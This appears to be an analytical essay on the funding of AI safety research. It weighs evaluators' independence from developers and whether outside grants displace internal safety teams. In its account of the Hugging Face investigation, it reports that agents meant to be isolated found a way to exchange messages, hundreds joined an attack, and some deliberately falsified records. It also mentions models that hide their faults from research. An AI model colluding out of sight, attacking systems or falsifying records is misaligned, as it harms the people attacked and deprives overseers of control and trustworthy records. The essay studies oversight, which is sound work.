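Suppose funded papers report a serious fault in 70 percent of tests of rivals' models and 50 percent of tests of the funder's own, while independent papers report 65 and 55 percent. The gap is 20 percentage points in the funded papers and 10 in the independent ones. The gap in the independent papers may exist because the funder's models really are safer, so the formula subtracts it from the gap in the funded papers, giving a leniency of 10 points.

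The study would need about 80 papers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 80 percent, and many more to detect a smaller difference. Anthropic's fellowship may have produced enough papers for a first attempt, but many fellows write papers together, and many of the fellowship's papers do not compare one developer's models with another's.

Even a large sample of papers would miss unpublished projects. Medical researchers partly address this problem by recording trials in public registers before they know the results. Developers could similarly publicly list every project they fund, along with its research question, when they make the award.

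## Which safety nonprofits accept developers' money

Comparing developer-funded research with independent research requires defining the two groups, and AI safety organisations define them differently. Several have also changed their definitions as the companies they study have grown richer.

### Organisations that refuse payment

The AI Now Institute, which works on policy and the social effects of AI, has the simplest rule. It has taken no money from corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable", since it became independent in mid-2022. The rule protects its credibility and probably doesn't restrict its work much, because a policy institute can criticise a company without the company's permission. However, it must rely on others for evidence about unreleased models.

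METR tests those models, so it cannot keep the same distance. It accepts free tokens and model access from developers but no payment. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or made at their direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. That ban, in place by November 2026, is stricter than its earlier position. In an undated fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' staff, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. On a $20 million budget, that would have allowed almost $10 million.

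METR argues that independent money has let it pursue the most promising research and helps to keep that research accurate. The main drawback is in hiring. Barnes explained that METR has to recruit people who might otherwise work for a developer, and that as AI companies' pay soars, its fundraising limits how many it can afford. The ban on donations from AI companies' staff also excludes many people who understand METR's work and have recently become rich. But there is good reason for it, because Anthropic's matching scheme would add company money to its employees' gifts.

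Redwood Research took no payment for its part in the Hugging Face investigation and said this was its standard policy for independent assessments. It is unclear whether Redwood would charge a developer for other kinds of work. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is also unpaid.

### Organisations that charge

Apollo Research thinks evaluators "should be fairly compensated for their work", as they are in older industries. It generally asks clients for a fair market fee and refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so OpenAI could buy a test from Apollo but not give it $1 million for general expenses.

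A fixed fee removes the evaluator's reward for a favourable result in the current test, but the client can still give its next contract to another evaluator. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market.

Apollo Research may now feel more of that pressure. In January 2026, two months after publishing these norms, it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money for other projects, to become a public benefit corporation. Such a company has a stated social purpose but can also have investors and make profits. Apollo's norms rule out investment from the developers it evaluates, but other investors could also want it to keep its clients happy.

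Another reason for FAR.AI and Epoch AI to charge is that when a charity tests a model for free, its donors pay for work that the developer could easily afford. FAR.AI's undated set of policies, *We are committed to transparency*, calls for charging companies market rates where practical, "to avoid subsidizing private actors". For the same reason, Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

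FAR.AI also caps income from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf at 10 percent of its annual revenue. It keeps the right to publish whatever is not confidential, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a flaw, but not to protect a company from competition. It signs confidentiality agreements, so it often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign one that would stop it commenting freely on public models.

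It isn't always clear whether income counts toward the cap. FAR.AI won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which includes money from developers. If that fund counts as acting for developers, and FAR.AI received the average award of at least $450,000 in one year, it would need total revenue of at least $4.5 million to stay within 10 percent.

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations but also does contract work for developers. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. Before it accepts a partner, it asks whether the work will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence. The FrontierMath dispute showed that these questions aren't enough, since Epoch was free to publish scores but many contributors to the benchmark didn't know who was paying for it.

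The Center for AI Safety has accepted grants from OpenAI's nonprofit, whose tax returns do not show what conditions either side set.

| Organisation | What it takes from developers | Main limits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | No donations | Refuses all corporate donors | Since mid-2022 |
| METR | Free tokens and access | No payment; no gifts from developers' staff | In force by November 2026; looser before |
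| Redwood Research | Free credits for the Hugging Face investigation | No payment for independent assessments | August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Fees | No pay that depends on results; no separate grants or investments | November 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Fees | At most 10 percent of revenue | Undated |
| Epoch AI | Fees and project funding | Seeks full editorial independence; discloses sponsorship | Undated; list of funders runs to October 2026 |
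| Center for AI Safety | Grants from OpenAI's nonprofit | None shown in the tax returns | 2023 and 2024 |

### A test: the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research. The case shows how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing payment. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked under a contract with METR, and the team wrote one report, so the two organisations did not independently check each other's work.

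OpenAI paid neither METR nor Redwood, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026). It gave the team free API credits, and the team estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. That is nearly as much as the average AI Safety Fund award, though the team needed the credits to analyse OpenAI's own records. METR's and Redwood's donors presumably covered the investigators' time, which by FAR.AI's reasoning means they subsidised a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

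OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators made changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what METR had marked in the text.

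#### What the report criticised

The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the examples the team found were small tests.

Yet the report contains very little criticism of OpenAI's decisions, because most of them were out of scope. The team could not assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent another attack, or examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants outside investigators to do much of this. It has called for them to check whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root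 cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner.

METR was more critical of the evidence it received. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and at first they had only about 285 transcripts. They had no contract to protect, so they could press OpenAI for more. They pointed out the gaps in two early versions of their report, and OpenAI invited them back each time, eventually raising the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

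OpenAI's own report drew partly on the team's work, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims. A reader who knew only that outsiders had investigated might assume they had endorsed both reports.

#### Pressure without payment

METR admitted in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns, METR wrote, "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive claims. The admission is strong evidence that refusing developers' money doesn't remove the incentive to please them. METR didn't say how much the wording changed, and even the investigators might find that hard to judge.

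A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and, if it disliked the result, could stop giving METR free tokens or leave METR out of the next investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary.

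This criticism is right about the source of the pressure but goes too far in dismissing the report. The investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and they also published the terms, so readers can judge how far to trust the findings. A fee would have covered the investigators' time but would not have given them access to the model or widened the scope. It would also have given them a second reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

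### Money that depends on developers' shares

A nonprofit that takes no money from AI developers can still depend on their success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which expects much new money from people who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecast that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He called this a modelled projection, and it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so.

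Most of the $40 billion would go to other causes. But if only 1 percent went to outside safety research, that would be $400 million a year, roughly ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to give it now.

Likely sources of this money include the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, pledges by Anthropic employees (including $112 billion in shares from the co-founders), and Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund. If stockholders approve the fund, it would start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation reported in 2026.

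A ban on developers' money leaves the status of some of these sources unclear. Anthropic will own the Public Benefit Fund, so a nonprofit that refuses company money would have to refuse the fund's grants too. A co-founder's personal gift is harder to classify. METR's published ban covers current employees, but it doesn't make clear whether METR could accept money from a co-founder who had left the company and kept her shares. She could also give to a pooled fund whose manager then chose METR without her direction. METR already accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises large donors. METR's full conflict-of-interest policy may be stricter than the short version on its donation page.

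#### What a fall in share prices would do

A nonprofit with a $20 million budget and no income from developers might get $16 million from one foundation that holds three quarters of its assets in Anthropic shares. If those shares lost 60 percent of their value, the foundation's assets would fall by 45 percent. If the foundation then cut all its grants in proportion, the nonprofit would lose $7.2 million, or 36 percent of its budget. A nonprofit under FAR.AI's 10 percent cap could lose every developer as a client and still lose a smaller share of its budget, provided its other donors kept up their giving.

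Real organisations' funding can be even more concentrated than this. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since June 2022, or 96 percent of the total on Epoch's list of donations. The list omits donations under $70,000 and gives no amount for one Schmidt Sciences grant. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also helped to launch Apollo (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). METR's donors are more varied and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street.

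Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair warning about the next few years but too strong for the present, because much of Coefficient Giving's money comes from an older fortune made at Facebook. Even that money came from a developer, though, since Facebook is now Meta, which trains its own frontier models.

The damage would depend partly on why the shares fell. If AI progress stalled, safety groups would lose money when their work had become less urgent. Conversely, Epoch AI says it invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks because they would gain value in the situations where its work matters most. But if shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, donations would shrink just when governments and the public most needed independent investigators.

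Donors whose wealth is in a developer's shares could also be reluctant to fund research that might lower the shares' value. If an evaluator's report cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent, the co-founders' $112 billion would shrink by $5.6 billion. Each nonprofit would bear only a small part of that loss, so it is unlikely to change what an evaluator writes. Donors' preference for researchers who share their views probably matters more.

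### Safeguards

FAR.AI's 10 percent cap on revenue from developers is the easiest safeguard to check from outside, because the organisation publishes its tax returns and promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for them. With $9 million of other income, FAR.AI could take $1 million from developers. If its other income fell to $6.3 million, the limit would fall to $700,000, and it would have to refuse any developer money above that just when it most needed funding. The cap applies to developers as a group, so one company could supply the whole 10 percent. It also allows a single philanthropist to supply the rest.

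Disclosure worked quite well in the Hugging Face case. METR's harshest critics used facts that METR had published, such as the value of the credits and OpenAI's right to redact. Readers could discount the findings accordingly, but the disclosure did not give METR more freedom. Some information about funding may also stay private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding and relationships with developers among the subjects that METR sorts by sensitivity, from public to known by only a few staff. Keeping some of this from its researchers might reduce the pressure on them, since they can't try to please a donor they don't know about, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check.

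Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This rule addresses conflicts of interest among employees who own shares, but not an evaluator's own need for clients. It will also become harder to follow as more former Anthropic and OpenAI employees with shares join evaluators, because a small team could have to exclude the people who know the most about a company's systems.

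There is some evidence that these protections affect behaviour. FAR.AI has rejected contracts, which suggests that it enforces its publication rule, though it hasn't named the companies or the terms. METR, which was unpaid, told Anthropic that its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Neither example shows what the same people would have done under weaker rules. A better test would compare how often paid and unpaid evaluators reach unwelcome conclusions when given the same access to the same model.

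An endowment, a large sum that is invested and spent slowly, would protect a nonprofit from both developers and philanthropists. At a withdrawal rate of 4 percent a year, an annual budget of $20 million would require a $500 million endowment. Until recently that was an unrealistic sum for an AI safety group, but it is little more than 1 percent of one year's giving in Berger's forecast. Donors could provide it in Anthropic shares, as long as the nonprofit could sell them immediately and diversify its investments. Its income would then depend much less on Anthropic's share price, and it could publish a report that damaged the company without worrying about its own budget.

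## Whether outside funding replaces internal safety work

Outside safety research could leave AI less safe if a developer treated it as a reason to do less of its own, even if the outside researchers were fully independent. Outsiders can report that a model deceives its testers, but only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it from release.

Outside funding replaces internal safety work if the developer would have done more of that work without the grants. Comparing its safety effort before and after the grants is not enough to show this. If a safety team grows from 40 people to 60 but would have reached 75 had the company funded no outsiders, the grants have displaced 15 positions. If a company closes a team of 25 because its leaders quarreled, and would have closed it anyway, the grants have displaced none. No one can observe what a company would have done without the grants,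 so the evidence has to come from theory, other industries, and the order and size of events at particular developers.

### Why using outside research takes inside researchers

A company that pays outsiders for research still needs people who can use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability and defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms acquire much of it as a by-product of their own R&D.

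If a university group publishes a method for detecting when a model conceals information, a developer needs someone to notice the paper, judge whether the method would work on a much larger model, and work out where it fits in training or monitoring. That person's colleagues must also know the subject well enough to act on what they are told.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms can buy this capacity only to a limited extent, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and problems, which new technical staff take a long time to learn. They quote a defence of keeping Bell Labs inside the telephone company AT&T on the grounds that its researchers had to understand both the latest technology and the telephone system's particular needs.

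A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, a condition called "lockout". It no longer notices signs that the field has become important, and returning later is more expensive without the knowledge it failed to build. A developer that left a line of safety research entirely to outsiders might therefore become unable to tell whether their work had succeeded.

Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own R&D to matter most when outside knowledge is complex and not aimed at the firm's needs. On this theory, a developer without specialists on its own staff would find it especially hard to use theoretical results from the Alignment Project, which OpenAI helps to fund.

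The theory is about commercial innovation, where a firm that misses a useful idea may lose sales to a rival that spots it. A developer that ignores a safety result may face no consequences until something goes wrong, so it has less incentive to keep the staff who would have understood the result.

### A test for complements

Economists call two activities complements when each makes the other more valuable. Let *V(I, O)* be the value of all safety work on a developer's models, where *I* is 1 if the developer has an internal team and 0 if it does not, and *O* is 1 or 0 in the same way for outside research. Internal and outside work are complements if:

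*V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) ≥ V(1, 0) − V(0, 0)*

The left side is the value an internal team adds when outsiders are already at work, and the right side is the value it adds when they are not. Equivalently, the gain from having both internal and outside work must be at least the sum of the gains from having each alone. In this invented example, value is the number of serious faults the developer fixes in a year.

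| | No outside research | Outside research |
|---|---|---|
| No internal team | 2 | 4 |
| Internal team | 10 | 17 |

The internal team adds 13 fixes when there is outside research and 8 when there is none, so internal and outside work are complements. Without an internal team, outside researchers achieve little because hardly anyone at the company acts on their reports.

If internal work and outside research together produced only 11 fixes, the internal team would add 7 fixes with outside research and 8 without it. The two would then be substitutes, perhaps because they found some of the same faults. Doing both would still fix the most faults, but outside research would give a manager slightly less reason to pay for the internal team.

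Even if outside and internal safety research complement each other, a company may still cut its internal team. Under a fixed safety budget, every dollar given to outsiders comes out of internal work. A manager who cares more about looking responsible than about fixing faults might also cut the team if a grant brought enough good publicity. The inequality tests only whether substitution would be unwise for a developer that wants safe models, not whether it happens.

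### Evidence from other industries

*In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006) concludes that internal R&D and outside knowledge are complements, though how strongly depends on the firm's circumstances. The figures below are from an earlier version, *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (2004), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

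The study used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers, with complete data for 269 firms that were trying to innovate. A firm counted as buying knowledge if it licensed technology, contracted out research, took over another company for its technology or hired away skilled staff. The study measured success by the share of 1992 sales from products that were new or substantially improved since 1990.

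| Strategy | Firms | Sales from new products |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |
| Internal R&D only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Outside knowledge only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Both | 178 | 20.5% |

Among firms that bought outside knowledge, those with internal R&D did 10.8 percentage points better than those without it, but among firms that bought none, they did 1.4 points worse. This fits the inequality, and the result held after Cassiman and Veugelers accounted for firms' size, industry, exports and spending on innovation.

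The result is fragile, however, because two of the four groups contain only 16 firms. Most firms in the "neither" group had also bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, so they were not innovating without help. When the study corrected for the fact that firms choose their own strategies, the data no longer confirmed complementarity. Cassiman and Veugelers attributed this to the correction's poor predictions of firms' choices.

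Belgian manufacturers that relied more on universities and research institutes for ideas were more likely to combine internal and outside work. AI safety also draws heavily on academic research, so this is mildly encouraging evidence that outside funding need not replace internal safety work. But the manufacturers bought knowledge to make products they could sell, while a safety grant may produce a finding that delays a sale.

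Evidence from American companies over a longer period is less reassuring. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, covers more than 4,000 listed companies from 1980 to 2006. Among those that published science, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents in the sample roughly doubled. New companies that published little explain part of the fall, but established companies that published science also cut back, by about 25 percent per decade. IBM's scientists published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

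Investors came to value companies' own scientific research less during this period, though they valued patents as much as before and inventions became no less dependent on science. Arora and colleagues list several possible reasons, including easier access to inventions from universities and start-ups, global competition, and managers' short-term thinking. They did not test which explanation was right.

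A company may also cut research because its rivals benefit from it. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) used data on 800,000 corporate publications to show that firms produce more research when their own inventions use it and less when rivals use it. A published method for blocking jailbreaks helps every developer, so a company could underinvest in such work even if it had never funded outside research.

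The most useful evidence distinguishes between the people, inventions and publications that outside research produces. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that university-trained people increase innovation in firms, while university inventions reduce firms' demand for internal research. A later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, estimated these effects using changes in US federal research budgets that affected some firms more than others. University publications alone produced little direct response.

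If AI developers behaved the same way, a grant that trained students would strengthen internal teams, because some of the students would later join them. A grant for a finished monitoring tool could reduce the developer's need to build its own. A theoretical paper might not replace any internal work, but only because nobody at the company was using it.

### Which safety tasks outsiders can take over

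Outside funding is more likely to replace internal safety work on some tasks than on others. Outsiders can't replace staff who control how a company trains its models, but they may be able to build a test of dangerous abilities as well as staff can.

| Task | Who is best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a model is trained | The developer | It controls the training |
| Stopping a release | The developer | Outsiders can only advise, unless the law gives them power |
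| Continuous monitoring of internal use | The developer | The records are confidential and someone must act on them quickly |
| Checking the developer's safety claims | Outsiders | Staff have a stake in the answer |
| Pursuing theory that managers think unpromising | Outsiders | They need no place in the company's plans |
| Building tests of dangerous abilities | Either | Many tests need subject experts more than secret information |
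| Studying faults in open-weight models | Either | Anyone can download the model |

For the last two tasks, substitution can be harmless or even efficient. If a university has already built a good test of biological risk, a developer gains little by building another. Substitution does harm when the developer also loses the people who would run the test, understand a bad result and argue for a delay. An Anthropic fellow devised a way to block classes of jailbreaks, for example, but the company still had to build it into the protections around its released models.

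OpenAI divided the work in much the same way in its February 2026 statement on the Alignment Project grant. It conceded that developers have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, but wrote that responsible development requires safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment".

Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up. An OpenAI researcher might be better at theory than a professor, but if she is also one of the few people who can study an unreleased model, OpenAI gives up more than the university does for each hour spent on theory. OpenAI should then leave most of the theory to the professor. It should still keep a few people who can follow the theory, because comparative advantage doesn't account for lockout, where a company without its own expertise becomes unable to use outside research.

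By OpenAI's reasoning, outside grants cannot replace its internal safety work. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, said the grant "complements our internal alignment work", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Whether it does depends on how much internal work OpenAI is doing, which recent events give reason to question.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

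Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams associated with safety or its mission, and it announced several grants to outsiders over roughly the same period. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) discussed the closures alongside OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and asked whether an outside programme could meaningfully substitute for in-house research.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Support for outsiders |
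|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Creates the Superalignment team and pledges 20% of its computing power | — |
| December 2023 | Publishes the weak-to-strong research | Superalignment Fast Grants |
| May 2024 | Dissolves Superalignment after its two leaders resign | — |
| September 2024 | Creates the Mission Alignment team | — |
| October 2024 | Dissolves the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, leaves | — |
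| February 2026 | News breaks that it has disbanded Mission Alignment | Alignment Project grant |
| April 2026 | — | Safety Fellowship |

The three teams were not equivalent, and Superalignment is the most important case. It did technical research, whereas Mission Alignment had seven employees and existed to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the two teams had different jobs, so Mission Alignment's closure is weak evidence of a loss of research capacity.

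#### The compute pledge

OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling superhuman AI. Its Superalignment team never received anything close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). They said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models.

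The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five sources said the problem grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning.

The wording of the pledge also made it hard to enforce. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it had to give the effort 20 units by July 2027. An even schedule would have supplied about four units in the ten months before the team closed. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the computing power would be spread evenly or come mostly in the fourth year.

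daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. This is a second-hand figure and deserves less weight than Kahn's interviews. A low share in the first year would not strictly have broken a promise that ran for four, but the repeated refusals make it hard to believe that a large allocation was on its way.

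#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI says it moved the work rather than ending it. It said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Goldman (2024) relayed a similar report from Bloomberg. According to Kahn, about 25 staff remained. In 2026, OpenAI also moved the Mission Alignment staff to other teams. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) links that change to a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across the company.

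There is a reasonable case for having safety researchers work beside the people training a model rather than in a separate team. They may see a problem months earlier. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that when technology changes quickly, a firm does better to expose many kinds of staff to outside ideas than to rely on one central group.

Unlike scattered researchers, a separate team has a leader who can fight for resources. Kahn's sources said that Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, had been the only member with enough influence to win computing power for the team. Many people also left the company instead of moving within it, so reassignment could not preserve their knowledge. Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman.

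After the closure, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn read as placing much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for controlling future ones. Less than two years later, OpenAI was funding theory outside the company. This is the most plausible sign of substitution in the record, because theory seems to have become a lower priority inside OpenAI before the company funded it elsewhere. But it also fits the division of labour that OpenAI defends. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many people at OpenAI still work on theory and whether they use the results it helps to fund.

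#### What the timing shows

OpenAI announced the Fast Grants while its Superalignment team was still working. It closed that team and AGI Readiness in 2024, and didn't announce another grant for outside alignment research until February 2026. This timing doesn't support the simple explanation that OpenAI replaced its own staff with outside researchers. Disputes among leaders, resignations and competition for chips explain the closures better than the grants do.

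The amounts also make it unlikely that outside funding replaces internal spending. Assuming each of the 25 remaining Superalignment staff cost $1 million a year, the team would have cost $25 million a year before any large experiments, while the Fast Grants were a single commitment of $10 million.

The team was short of processors, which product teams and other researchers also wanted. OpenAI awarded the Fast Grants in cash, so cancelling them would not have freed any processors for the team. The grantees also could not have taken over research that required OpenAI's unreleased models.

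A small grant could replace a larger amount of internal safety work by improving the company's reputation. Suppose pressure from politicians, customers and employees would lead a developer to spend $100 million a year on internal safety. If a well-publicised grant of $7.5 million eased that pressure, and the developer then spent $85 million internally, total safety spending would fall to $92.5 million. Comparing the size of the grant with the internal budget would not reveal this effect.

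David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, called OpenAI's support for the Alignment Project "invaluable", according to Computer Weekly. The institute that runs the project also tests developers' models, so OpenAI could benefit from its goodwill. There is no evidence that the grant made British officials less demanding.

OpenAI announced the Safety Fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had closed two of its safety teams, and The Next Web led its story with the timing. OpenAI may have chosen the moment to soften the criticism, but the programme had fixed dates, topics and mentors, so it must have been in preparation for some time. If the aim was to protect the company's reputation, the announcement partly backfired, because it gave reporters a reason to list the closed teams.

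Internal documents would be the best evidence of reputational substitution. A memo that cited a grant as a reason to reject a safety team's request would be close to proof. Outsiders could also check whether officials asked a developer fewer questions about its internal resources after it announced a grant.

### Anthropic, where both sides seem to have grown

Anthropic's fellowship has grown well beyond its pilot, and the company may have hired about 70 people from it, so outside funding has probably added to its internal staff rather than replaced it.

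This evidence is still weaker than it looks. Anthropic might have hired many of the same people without a fellowship, and without a consistent public count of its safety staff, we can't tell how many others left. Cassiman and Veugelers warn that two activities can rise together because something else drives both. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is revenue, which was about seven times as high in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. A company growing that fast could expand both its fellowship and its safety team while giving safety a shrinking share of its resources.

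The fellowship also takes up some internal staff time. If a mentor spends four hours a week on a fellow who works 40, the arrangement is worthwhile only if an hour of the fellow's work is worth at least a tenth of an hour of the mentor's. A promising researcher's work should easily be worth that much. The loss would be greater if the mentor were one of the few people able to investigate a fault in an unreleased model and a release date were close.

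Anthropic has acknowledged that it has a commercial reason to keep safety work inside the company, because customers value models that behave reliably. This incentive should protect research on reliability more than research on whether to stop a release. The total number of safety staff could therefore rise while the number working on the least profitable questions fell.

### When outsiders move inside

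Developers' programmes may do more to draw researchers away from outside safety work than to replace internal safety work. The Belgian study counted hiring away skilled staff as a way of buying outside knowledge. By that definition, a fellowship that ends in a job offer is partly a way of buying outside knowledge, even if the developer describes it as support for independent research.

Whether the public gains depends on what the recruit would have done otherwise. A specialist in monitoring AI agents who joins a developer can work on the developer's own systems, where she may prevent accidents that no outsider would have known about. But if she would otherwise have joined a group that checks developers' claims, that group loses someone hard to replace. METR already finds it difficult to compete with developers' pay.

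If 15 of Anthropic's 70 or so recruits would otherwise have become independent evaluators, outside evaluation would have lost more than twice as many people as METR's embedded team of six. If nearly all of them would have joined other technology companies, the fellowship would have brought new people into safety while taking few from outside safety groups. Anthropic could find out by asking applicants about their other offers and tracking where those it narrowly rejected went instead.

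Employees also leave developers to join outside groups. They know how a developer makes decisions and can tell an outside group which records to ask for. But they may still own shares in the company, and confidentiality agreements can limit what they say. Kahn reported that staff who left OpenAI before May 2024 had to sign terms that threatened their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced these terms and was changing the paperwork.

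Grants could reduce the loss of outside researchers to developers by requiring recipients to stay outside for a set period. For example, a developer could fund a three-year research post at a university and agree not to recruit the holder during that time. The holder could still join a developer later, but would first have time to finish work that a prospective employer might dislike.

### Automated safety research

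AI models could change the case for paying outside researchers by doing more of the research. Much safety research involves the same tasks as other AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Models that speed up AI research, as METR thinks Anthropic's may already do, should therefore be able to speed up safety work too.

AI agents that can do safety research weaken the argument for funding outsiders as extra labour. A fellow on Anthropic's 2026 terms costs about $125,000 for four months. If agents could produce work of the same quality for $20,000 in computing, the company could run six projects for the price of one fellow. It could also run them on unreleased models without giving outsiders access. The company would probably first bring in-house the tasks that either side can do, such as building another test of dangerous abilities.

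The argument for funding outsiders as checkers becomes stronger when one model carries out the research. A model that has learned to hide its faults might design experiments that fail to reveal them, and 100 studies by that model could all share the same mistake. Outsiders who use a rival's model, or do the critical steps themselves, are less likely to repeat it. OpenAI's argument for "uncorrelated work" outside the company therefore applies even better to this kind of research.

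Developers could also end up with too few people to review the studies their models produce. If 50 safety staff can each review 10 studies a year, and the models produce 2,000 a year, no person will read three quarters of them. Outsiders could examine a random sample and report how often the conclusions were wrong, but they would need the underlying data as well as the papers.

Automation helps outsiders too, but it makes them more dependent on developers. The Hugging Face investigators relied on free credits from OpenAI to have AI agents read the records. They still trusted a human researcher's judgement more than the agents', which is a reason to keep paying people. But a stipend without a large computing budget will buy less and less research, and few philanthropists can supply computing as cheaply as the company that owns the model.

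Substitution will also become harder to spot from staff numbers. A developer whose models do most of its research could double its safety work without hiring anyone. It could also keep a full safety team but give it too few chips to be useful, which is roughly what Superalignment's staff described. The share of computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure. A developer could promise safety a fixed percentage of its research computing each quarter, define what counts as safety, and let an embedded evaluator publish the result.
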